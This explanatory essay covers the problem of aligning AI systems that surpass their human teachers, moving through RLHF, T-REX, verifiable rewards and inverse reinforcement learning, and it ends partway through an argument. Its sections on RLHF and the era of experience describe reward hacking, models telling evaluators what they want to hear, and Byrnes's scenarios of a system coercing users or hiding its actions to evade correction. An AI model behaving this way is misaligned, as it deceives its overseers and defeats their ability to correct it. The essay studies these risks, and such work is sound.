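# Aligning AI systems that go beyond any human teacher

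## What does it mean for an AI to go beyond its teacher?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. It takes a research field because nobody writes out a modern system's behaviour by hand. Engineers take a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and run a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the output. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, framed the resulting problem as how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". They set aside the question of whose intentions should count when users disagree.

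In training, the measure of "better output" is the training signal, which determines which behaviour the learning algorithm strengthens. The signal may be an example to copy, a label or a score. For a few tasks, a computer can produce it without human help, for instance by checking whether a program won a game of Go. For most useful work, it comes from a teacher, the person or people whose examples or judgements train the system. This works as long as the teacher can either demonstrate the task or judge the system's work. An AI goes beyond its teacher, in the sense that worries alignment researchers, when it takes on work that the teacher can neither demonstrate nor judge.

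Researchers split alignment into two parts, outer and inner. Outer alignment is the task of finding a training signal that rewards the behaviour people want. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) frames this as the question of whether we would like a system that really was trying to optimise what we train it for. Inner alignment is the task of getting the trained system to pursue what the signal rewards, rather than something that merely coincided with it in training.

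A national power grid company might use an AI system to write to customers. If the company rewards notices that lead to few phone calls, a notice that leaves out the phone number scores well, which is an outer fault because the reward itself is wrong. The company might instead reward notices that customers understand, but the clearest notices in training might always be the shortest. A system that learned to aim for shortness would then score perfectly in training and fail the first time a notice needed a long explanation. This is an inner fault, because the system learned the wrong aim even though the reward was right.

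### Learning from examples and from judgements

A demonstration is an example of a human doing the task, for the system to imitate. For a language model, the teacher writes good answers to a set of requests, and the algorithm adjusts the network to give each next word of those answers a higher probability. The network has already learned from a huge body of web text by the same rule, but it still needs the demonstrations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a large model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". After training only on web text, the model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model that has been through the later stages of training answers in two sentences and stops.

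Good demonstrations take skilled people a lot of time, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to write down. A system that imitates also cannot go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors", as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote in *AI safety via debate*. If the clerks at the grid company each make different typing slips, the system can average them out, but it will learn any bad habit that all the clerks share.

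In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human teachers choose the better of two answers instead of writing the ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as often much easier. Training usually starts with a system that has already learned from demonstrations, then follows three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons of model answers. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce from a public dataset, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The human picks the second answer, and the choice is added to the data.

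The second step is to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which output a human would prefer. Engineers usually make one by taking a language model, removing its last layer and putting in a layer that gives out a single number, the score *r*. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. For answers *A* and *B* to the same request,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

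If two answers have equal scores, people are predicted to pick each one half the time. If *A* leads by one point, they are predicted to pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95 per cent. To fit the scores, the algorithm minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair in which the chosen answer leads by two points adds 0.13 to the total, and a pair in which it trails by two adds 2.13, so the pairs that the network ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on the fit.

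The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding a hundred points to every score changes no prediction. The comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

The third step is to train the system against the reward model. The system writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the system π that maximises

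$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where *x* is a request, *y* the system's answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> the system as it stood after the demonstrations. The term *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new system's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, as Liu and colleagues explain, the system may drift off and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The general name for this is reward hacking: scoring well by a route the designers did not intend.

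In this last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so a modest number of human judgements can guide a large amount of training. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, used comparisons of answers to 33,000 requests to train its reward model and another 31,000 requests for the reinforcement learning.

Developers have since added to the recipe. Lambert treats RLHF as one stage of three, between imitation and training on verifiable rewards, which are scores from a mechanical check such as a proof checker or a unit test. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that developers usually have an AI check whether a model's actions are consistent with a preference model, or with a "spec" or "constitution", which are documents that set out how the model should behave. Human teachers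 are then less directly involved but still needed, because people decide what goes into the document and somebody has to be able to tell whether the AI evaluator applied it properly.

### Three kinds of task

The kind of teaching a person can give an AI depends on the task. Irving and colleagues sort tasks into those a person can do, those a person can judge but not do, and those a person can neither do nor judge. The grid company can give its AI a task of each kind.

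On Monday the AI writes a notice telling customers that the power will be off on Thursday morning. Any clerk in the office could write that notice. The company can give the AI a few hundred old notices as demonstrations, and a clerk will see if the AI's version is wrong.

Next it works on scheduling. Every day the company has to decide which power stations run in which hours, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost and no line is overloaded. The company has a program for this, and the AI finds a much faster one, built on an idea that no engineer there would have had, so none of them could have demonstrated it. But they can test it by running the new program on a thousand past days, checking that every schedule meets demand and respects the limits on the lines, and comparing the costs. A score from those tests is a good training signal even if the engineers never understand why the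 program works.

Then the AI proposes a thirty-year redesign of the whole grid. The plan covers which stations to close, where to build lines and storage, and how to set prices so that private firms build the rest. Nobody can trace its effects, which depend on weather, industry, household habits and politics, and on how the plan's thousands of parts interact. An engineer can check a substation or a cost estimate, but no engineer or committee of engineers can tell whether the plan as a whole is better than a rival plan or contains a mistake that will matter in year nineteen.

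Irving and colleagues draw a rough parallel between ways of training AI and classes of problems in computer science. Learning from demonstrations resembles P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Learning from judgements resembles NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Harder classes beyond these include problems whose answers are hard even to check.

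Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, similarly sorted tasks by where the signal comes from. Some tasks have an "algorithmic" signal, some have a "human" one, and some are "beyond human". Their example of the last is designing a transit system, which is similar to the grid redesign. They also mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

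The scheduling program shows that superhuman skill does not by itself prevent an AI's teachers from supervising it, since the engineers can supervise the program even though they could not have produced it. Leike and colleagues give the example of the famous 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games of Go, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. People could judge the result by the rules of Go, but they have no equivalent for judging the redesign.

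### The missing signal

The central claim is that, for tasks people can neither do nor judge, no available source of labels tracks what people want, so more labels from the same source do not help. This is narrower than the claim that superhuman AI is hard to control.

The company can still show a panel two redesigns, collect the panel's choices, fit a reward model and train against it, and no step will produce an error message. Suppose that plan *A* is better, but plan *B* comes with a more reassuring report, and 70 per cent of raters therefore choose *B*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, *B* then scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than *A*. A hundred comparisons estimate this lead to within roughly 0.2, and ten thousand to within 0.02, so the extra 9,900 judgements make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

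Averaging raters' judgements removes errors that differ from one rater to the next, but not errors that raters share. When nobody can follow a plan's consequences, raters are likely to share many errors, because they all rely on the same surface features. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls work of this sort "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for evaluation and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Demonstrations are no better than comparisons for such tasks, since a thousand redesigns by human planners would teach the AI to plan as human planners do.

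Christiano and colleagues grant that people may be able to judge such work in the very long run by waiting for its results, but learning from that feedback would be very slow. With the grid, people would get one result after thirty years and would not see how the rival plan would have turned out.

The claim covers only signals from unaided people on the task itself. An AI that learned good habits on notices and schedules might still carry them over to the redesign, somebody might infer people's goals from their behaviour, and people with the right help might turn out to be decent judges. These are the proposals now under consideration, and each is an attempt to get a signal from somewhere else or to do without one.

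Jan Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, illustrates the problem with a graph of task difficulty against AI progress. As AI improves, it can tackle harder tasks, but the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate stays flat because a better model doesn't make people better at evaluating its work. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. In a statement of its approach to alignment research, OpenAI likewise acknowledged that RLHF, its own method, assumes that humans can accurately evaluate what the system does. People were pretty good at this at the time, but OpenAI expected more capable models to take on tasks that are much harder to evaluate, such as finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

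The picture simplifies in two ways. First, it puts all tasks on one scale, although chess, as Leike remarked in the same talk, is very hard to play well and trivial to score. The lines therefore cross at different times for different kinds of work, and for some they may never cross. Second, the flat line stands for people working alone, and Leike has spent much of his research trying to raise it with AI assistance. A later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), recast the problem as a yes-or-no question with no answer key. One example is whether a human came to harm at any point in an AI agent's long series of actions.

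In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that AI had not really gone beyond its human teachers, because people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Leike agreed in January 2026, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment was still "on easy mode" because researchers could read what the models produced. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they described. By September, Pachocki was reporting that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable. In a post that month, quoted in Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (2026), Hubinger said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

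### What "aligned" can mean when nobody can judge

If alignment means acting on the user's intentions, it is unclear what an aligned redesign of the grid would be, because the managers' intentions cover only part of it. They want the grid to be reliable and affordable, but they have no view on the layout of a substation planned for twenty years from now, and could not form a sensible one.

Alignment can't be defined as approval. Any plan that the board signs would then count as aligned, even one it signs because the bad news is hidden on page 900. OpenAI warns of this danger with human feedback, since models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear.

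A better candidate is that an aligned system does what people would want if they understood. By this definition, the redesign is aligned if the people it serves would choose it over the alternatives once they understood all its consequences. Christiano and colleagues discuss what humans "would" prefer if we relaxed their cognitive limitations, but they think a model of human thought good enough to predict such preferences would be extremely complex. They also think data could not single out the right model, because nobody ever observes the true preferences. This is a serious objection to using the idea as a training signal, but a weaker one to using it as a definition, since a plan can be good or bad for people whether or not anyone can find out.

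The definition is still imprecise. Understanding everything about a national grid would change a person, and it is not obvious that the changed person's wishes should bind the original person. People who understood the plan perfectly might also still disagree about whether, for example, rural customers should pay more so that cities have fewer blackouts.

A weaker version avoids most of this. It requires only that the plan have no flaw that would make people reject it once they knew about the flaw. Suppose the redesign saves money by leaving the north of the country dependent on a single line every winter. The managers would reject the plan if they were told this, and they would not need superhuman intelligence to do so. This version cannot pick the best of several sound plans, but it does cover the failure that Hubinger's essay focuses on, in which a system does things too complex for its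 overseers to understand, "with problems that are too subtle for you to catch".

Under either version, an aligned system can still fail. Pachocki describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and an AI that tries can still be unlucky. If the grid redesign fails because an industry that everyone expected to grow collapses in year twelve, the failure gives the managers no grounds for calling the AI misaligned.

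## How can a machine surpass the people it learned from?

AI systems can surpass the people they learn from by averaging out people's mistakes, combining what different people know, extending a trend beyond the best example, or learning directly from the world. The question for alignment is whether the source of the extra ability also contains information about what people want. The grid redesign requires both knowledge of how a power grid behaves over thirty years and some signal about which of the possible grids people would choose.

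### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five engineers check substation designs, and each is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a design is sound. They work independently, so one engineer's error makes nobody else's more likely. The company follows the majority, which is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5=0.309+0.360+0.168\approx 0.84$$

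The panel is right about 84 per cent of the time, although no member does better than 70. With 101 such engineers, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Now suppose the engineers share a blind spot. One design in five has a kind of fault that their training never covered. Each engineer is right on only 10 per cent of those designs and 85 per cent of the rest, so the individual average is still 70 per cent. The panel of five is now right 78 per cent of the time. It judges about 97 per cent of the ordinary designs correctly, but fewer than 1 per cent of those with the unfamiliar fault, which is far worse than one engineer alone. Adding engineers raises the panel's overall accuracy towards 80 per cent but never above it.

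An imitating model can hold this kind of vote without anyone organising it, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). A model trained to predict players' next moves learns how often they would choose each move. If 40 per cent of players would win the queen in some position and the rest would split among a dozen different blunders, the model gives winning the queen a probability of 40 per cent. If it picks moves in those proportions, it plays like a random member of the crowd, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, such a model cannot outscore the crowd's best player. But engineers can lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output, and near zero the model wins the queen every time.

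Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games from the website Lichess to train separate chess models on players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but the model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers attribute this to less varied moves in its data, which left less disagreement to cancel out. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000.

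Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where weak players tend to blunder. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Averaging also passes on information about what people want, but only what the teachers know. If the grid company's planners all misjudge what a town will accept, the model will misjudge it more consistently than they did.

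### Pooling what many people know

People also differ in what they know. Hydrologists write about water and entomologists write about insects, so a model that imitates the typical answer to each question gives specialist answers on both. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, calls this specialisation. Zhang and colleagues proved that it works in an extreme case, where each expert is perfect on one set of questions and guesses at random on all the others. The random guesses are spread over many answers while the expert always gives the right one, so the right answer is the most common and a model at low temperature gives it on every question. The method depends on informed people doing most of the writing, and Cunningham notes that the same model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

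A pooled system can fairly easily beat the best single person over a wide range of questions. Beating the best available person on every question is harder, because the system then has to work out something that none of its teachers knew. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned, from a long run of astronomical records, a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it may give the astronomers' answer, because that is how people answer such questions, but it may give the true position when completing a partial observation record for that date. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates removing noise and selecting the right expert from generalising to new skills, and finds in experiments with simulated experts that diverse data helps.

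Cunningham had no clear real case in 2023. There has been a candidate since May 2026, when an OpenAI model got a new result on the unit-distance problem, Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model's construction for this geometry problem came from number theory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom attributed the success to patience combined with familiarity with the tools of many fields.

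The same pool holds a great deal of information about what people want, in complaints, contracts, novels and objections to planning applications. A model trained on all of it may well predict a town's reaction to a new power line better than any one planner could. But wants do not combine the way facts do. When two hydrologists disagree about a river's flow, a measurement can show which of them is right. A model can learn perfectly what rural and urban customers each think about who should pay for the grid, and that still won't determine how the redesign should divide the cost.

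### Extending a ranking beyond the best example

A person who does a task badly can often still tell which of two bad attempts is worse. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that relies on this ability. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour. Most earlier methods looked for a goal that made the demonstrator seem nearly perfect, so they reproduced the demonstrator's failings. T-REX instead looks for a goal that explains why one attempt ranks above another.

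A network gives a reward *r*(*s*) to each moment *s* of a video game, and the rewards over an attempt τ add up to its total. The network fits the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula that RLHF uses:

$$P(\tau_j \text{ ranks above } \tau_i)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)-\sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s)\Big)$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a player to maximize this learned reward, and the player can reach a higher total than any of the examples.

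For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took twelve attempts by half-trained programs and ranked them by the true score. The network learned from thousands of pairs of clips with the score display hidden. The results below are for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
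| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX outperformed the best example it learned from in seven of eight games. When paid online workers ranked the examples, it still did so in five of the eight, even though the workers ordered only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly.

The results on individual games are less reassuring. On Hero the player never scored a point. On Pong the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner. The biggest success, on Q*bert, was partly luck. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the player happened on a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations had shown.

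Unlike averaging and pooling, T-REX extends the information about what people want as well as the skill. It assumes that whatever separated poor attempts from worse ones will also separate good attempts from better ones. If the grid company ranked twelve old plans, and the better ones happened to have more transmission lines, the learned reward might favour covering the country in them. Brown and colleagues could see where their method had failed because every Atari game has a true score, whereas the company would have only the learned reward.

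### Taking the reward from the world

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program then explored many continuations and picked a move that was usually better than the network's first choice. The network learned to predict both the move the search picked and the eventual winner, which made the next search better. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its better moves came from computation, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

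David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draw a general lesson from such systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They point out that AlphaZero, the successor program, found chess and Go strategies that changed how people play. They also describe AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program.

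Verifiable rewards bring the same approach to language models. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and a mechanical check gives each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one common scheme, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If a single attempt succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the successful attempt gets +0.94 and each failure gets −0.06. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer in advance or understand the one the model found. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems it can already solve occasionally.

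In mathematics the check can be extremely strict. In the programming language Lean, an author writes out a theorem and its proof, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). The proof passed a check in Lean, which "all but guarantees its correctness", according to Scientific American.

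On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim about how long waves can stay sharply focused, in every number of dimensions. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. A Lean version of the new proof was ready a day later, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem shows that the permanent of a table of numbers can't be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant, a similar quantity, can. The question had been open since the 1970s.

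By then many mathematicians had objected to how the companies were doing it. In September Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They were criticising the goals of AI companies, but their complaint has the form of an outer alignment problem. When people wrote all the proofs, somebody nearly always understood each new one, so a proof was a good sign of understanding. A system rewarded only for proofs that pass a proof checker can produce them without that understanding.

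In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. OpenAI has conceded part of the medallists' point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof, calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

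### Can experience replace human judgement?

Silver and Sutton want to take this approach far beyond mathematics. If a system learns from experts who judge its proposals before anyone has tried them, it cannot discover strategies that those experts underrate. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago and so explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same. They therefore favour "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened when a proposal was tried. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from people who had eaten the cake, but not from a chef who had only read the recipe.

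Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement is a safe goal for a general-purpose system, and sketch a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a network picks and combines measurements to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. At the upper level, feedback on the user's satisfaction adjusts the network. A little human feedback could then steer a lot of learning, and if a system began to turn the world into paperclips, signs of human distress would change its reward in time to stop it. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that such systems may be harder to interpret and give people fewer chances to intervene.

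Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning systems, agrees that experience will produce superhuman ability. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that nobody has specified a reward that would make such a system behave well. A powerful system rewarded for the user's fitness could force the user to exercise under threat of death, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. If it were rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result in five years, it could steal money for tutors or bribe the examiner.

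Byrnes argues that the upper level does not fix the scheme. If every available combination of measurements rewards something dangerous, choosing cleverly among them won't help, and the system could also raise the satisfaction signal by coercing or manipulating the user. Silver and Sutton hope to correct bad rewards by trial and error. Byrnes accepts that this works today, since engineers can switch off a misbehaving system and edit its reward, but he argues that a system that plans well enough would foresee the correction and prepare for it, for example by hiding what it was doing.

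Byrnes also explains why the decent behavior of language models may be false reassurance about systems that learn from rewards. A language model that learns from human text directly copies what it observes people doing, so it picks up ordinary decency along with grammar. A system that learns from rewards doesn't directly copy what it observes. It can watch a man queue for ice cream and learn that queuing gets people ice cream, without becoming inclined to wait its turn.

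Byrnes's most alarming predictions assume a system that learns almost entirely from rewards. The language models of 2026 learn from human text first and from rewards afterwards, so some of the decency they pick up from that text may survive. He also relies on the premise, restated in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), that reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language". This is less true than it was, because developers now have AI evaluators score behaviour against written principles. Byrnes replies to such proposals that a learned judge changes the form of reward hacking but does not end it. Whether he is right depends on how reliably the judge scores behaviour while a stronger system searches for its mistakes.

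The 2026 proofs support Silver and Sutton on ability, but Byrnes has the stronger argument on conduct, because Silver and Sutton's scheme ultimately relies on the user's satisfaction, which is still human feedback. Measured results would also come too late for the grid redesign. A simulator could provide them sooner only if its builders had already modeled the weather, the industry and the politics correctly.

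Mechanical checks could still help the grid company a good deal. It could write a model of the grid and ask its AI for a plan, together with a Lean proof that supply meets demand in each of ten thousand simulated winters. The engineers could rely on that proof without understanding it. But the proof would be just as valid if the plan met demand by raising prices until poorer households stopped heating their homes. The company could add a condition that rules this out, but only after somebody had thought of it, and the proof checker can't identify missing conditions.

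## Can an AI work out what people want from what they do?

The grid company has decades of records of what its operators and planners did. Nobody can label the thirty-year redesign as good or bad, but an AI could study the records, work out what those people were trying to achieve, and pursue it with better forecasts and far more computing power. This is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). T-REX is an IRL method that learns from ranked behaviour, but most IRL methods have no ranking and use the behaviour alone. If IRL worked for people in general, it would supply the missing signal, because the AI could learn from what people do without anyone having to judge its plans.

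### From behaviour to a goal

An IRL program needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is that people mostly choose well but make random errors, and make costly errors less often than cheap ones. In symbols, a person with reward function *R* in situation *s* takes action *a* with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_R(s,a')}}$$

where *Q<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The program then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of reward functions that make the observed actions likely.

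Suppose an operator decides each stormy evening whether to keep a spare power station running. If the operator cares most about blackouts, running it is worth 2 points more than switching it off. If the operator cares most about fuel costs, running it is worth 1 point less. The formula predicts that the first kind of operator runs the station on 88 per cent of stormy evenings and the second kind on 27 per cent. Each stormy evening with the station running therefore multiplies the odds that the operator cares most about blackouts by about 3.3, and three such evenings raise the odds from even to about 35 to 1. The AI can then work to prevent blackouts, using a better weather forecast than the operator had.

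Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can give wrong answers about what people want when their errors are not random. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After she relaxes for six days, an IRL program that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A program that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

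Better prediction doesn't reliably fix such mistakes. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A theory that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it could easily do worse. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) raises a similar problem with a driving task. If an IRL program assumes that drivers notice everything when their attention is actually limited, there may still always be some reward function that fits what they do. For example, when a driver crosses a patch of ice without seeing it, the program can mistake this for a preference for driving on ice.

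### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Paul Christiano posed a version of this problem that assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that human wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem, because real systems have far less to work with, but he thought it remained wide open even with these resources.

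For the grid company's chief planner, the table would list her response to every report, emergency and conversation, including her answer to any question about her own goals. An AI with this table could predict her perfectly and so do her job exactly as well as she does.

An AI with this table could not yet do the job any better than she does. If she would overlook the danger of leaving the north of the country on a single line, the table records that oversight, and an AI that follows the table will repeat it. To improve on her, the AI has to treat some entries as mistakes and others as expressions of what she wants. Any improvement on her performance therefore comes from the model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

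The table doesn't contain that model. In machine learning, we normally choose the model that predicts the data better, but here two models can predict every entry perfectly and still differ in which entries they treat as mistakes. One might treat her neglect of the north as an oversight, and the other as a sign of a low opinion of northerners. Nothing she could do would show which model is right unless we had already decided how to interpret it.

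The models of mistakes that researchers have written by hand are very simple, usually some form of random noise. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a messy set of processes that evolution shaped, not from a rational agent with noise added. A principled search for what the brain optimises might well return "reproductive success", which is not what researchers are looking for. He expects that fully describing how people depart from their goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour.

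IRL can still work on narrow tasks. Christiano thinks it can handle driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, but that it probably can't design a city or set good policies. Redesigning the grid is much more like designing a city than like driving.

### One behaviour, many goals

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), turned this worry into a theorem. They describe a person with two objects. The reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner *p* is everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's intelligence, habits and biases. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, which states what the person does in every situation, so that

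$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to split it into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This theorem holds because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

For example, the operator with the spare station runs it in storms and switches it off in calm weather. Here are three accounts of why the operator runs it in storms.

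| Account | Reward for running it | Reward for switching it off | How the operator chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | +1 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Runs it |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | −1 | +1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Runs it |
| Habit, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Always runs it in a storm | Runs it |

In calm weather the signs reverse, and in all three accounts the operator switches the station off. Watching a thousand more evenings won't show which account is right, because all three predict the same action every evening. Asking the operator won't either, because saying "I want to keep the lights on" is one more action, and an anti-rational operator who wanted blackouts would say it too.

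The accounts lead to different outcomes only when an AI competently pursues the inferred reward. Under the rational account, it keeps the station running in storms. Under the anti-rational account, it shuts the station down just when the country needs it. Under the habit account, it has no reason to prefer one plan for the grid to another.

An AI can't eliminate the risk of doing badly by choosing a cautious plan. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any plan, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best plan by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose that under the reward function that separates the best and worst plans most, the best scores 100 and the worst scores 0. A plan that scores 40 falls 60 short. A plan that scores 70 falls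 only 30 short, but it falls 70 short if people want the opposite, so every plan falls at least 50 short under one of the two reward functions. The proof concerns the worst case, which may not happen, but behaviour alone can't rule it out.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to say when an AI has manipulated someone. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, also by Armstrong, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button. The outsider may have changed what the agent wants, or made it act against what it still wants. Even reading the agent's full program, which is only a few lines long, does not show which of these happened.

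### Why the simplest account isn't the right one

Scientists face a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here, even though the anti-rational operator looks needlessly complicated.

The complexity of an account here is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. The habit account needs that program and a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it might take 1,000,100 bits. No account can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits, because running its planner on its reward also reproduces the behaviour. The habit account is therefore always close to the simplest one possible, however simple the true account may be.

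The account we would recognise as right also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. If that takes another 50,000 bits, a rule that halves an account's probability for each extra bit will make the habit account 2<sup>49,900</sup> times as probable. Adding two minus signs to the right account (*p*, *R*) also gives (−*p*, −*R*), which has the opposite goal and almost exactly the same length.

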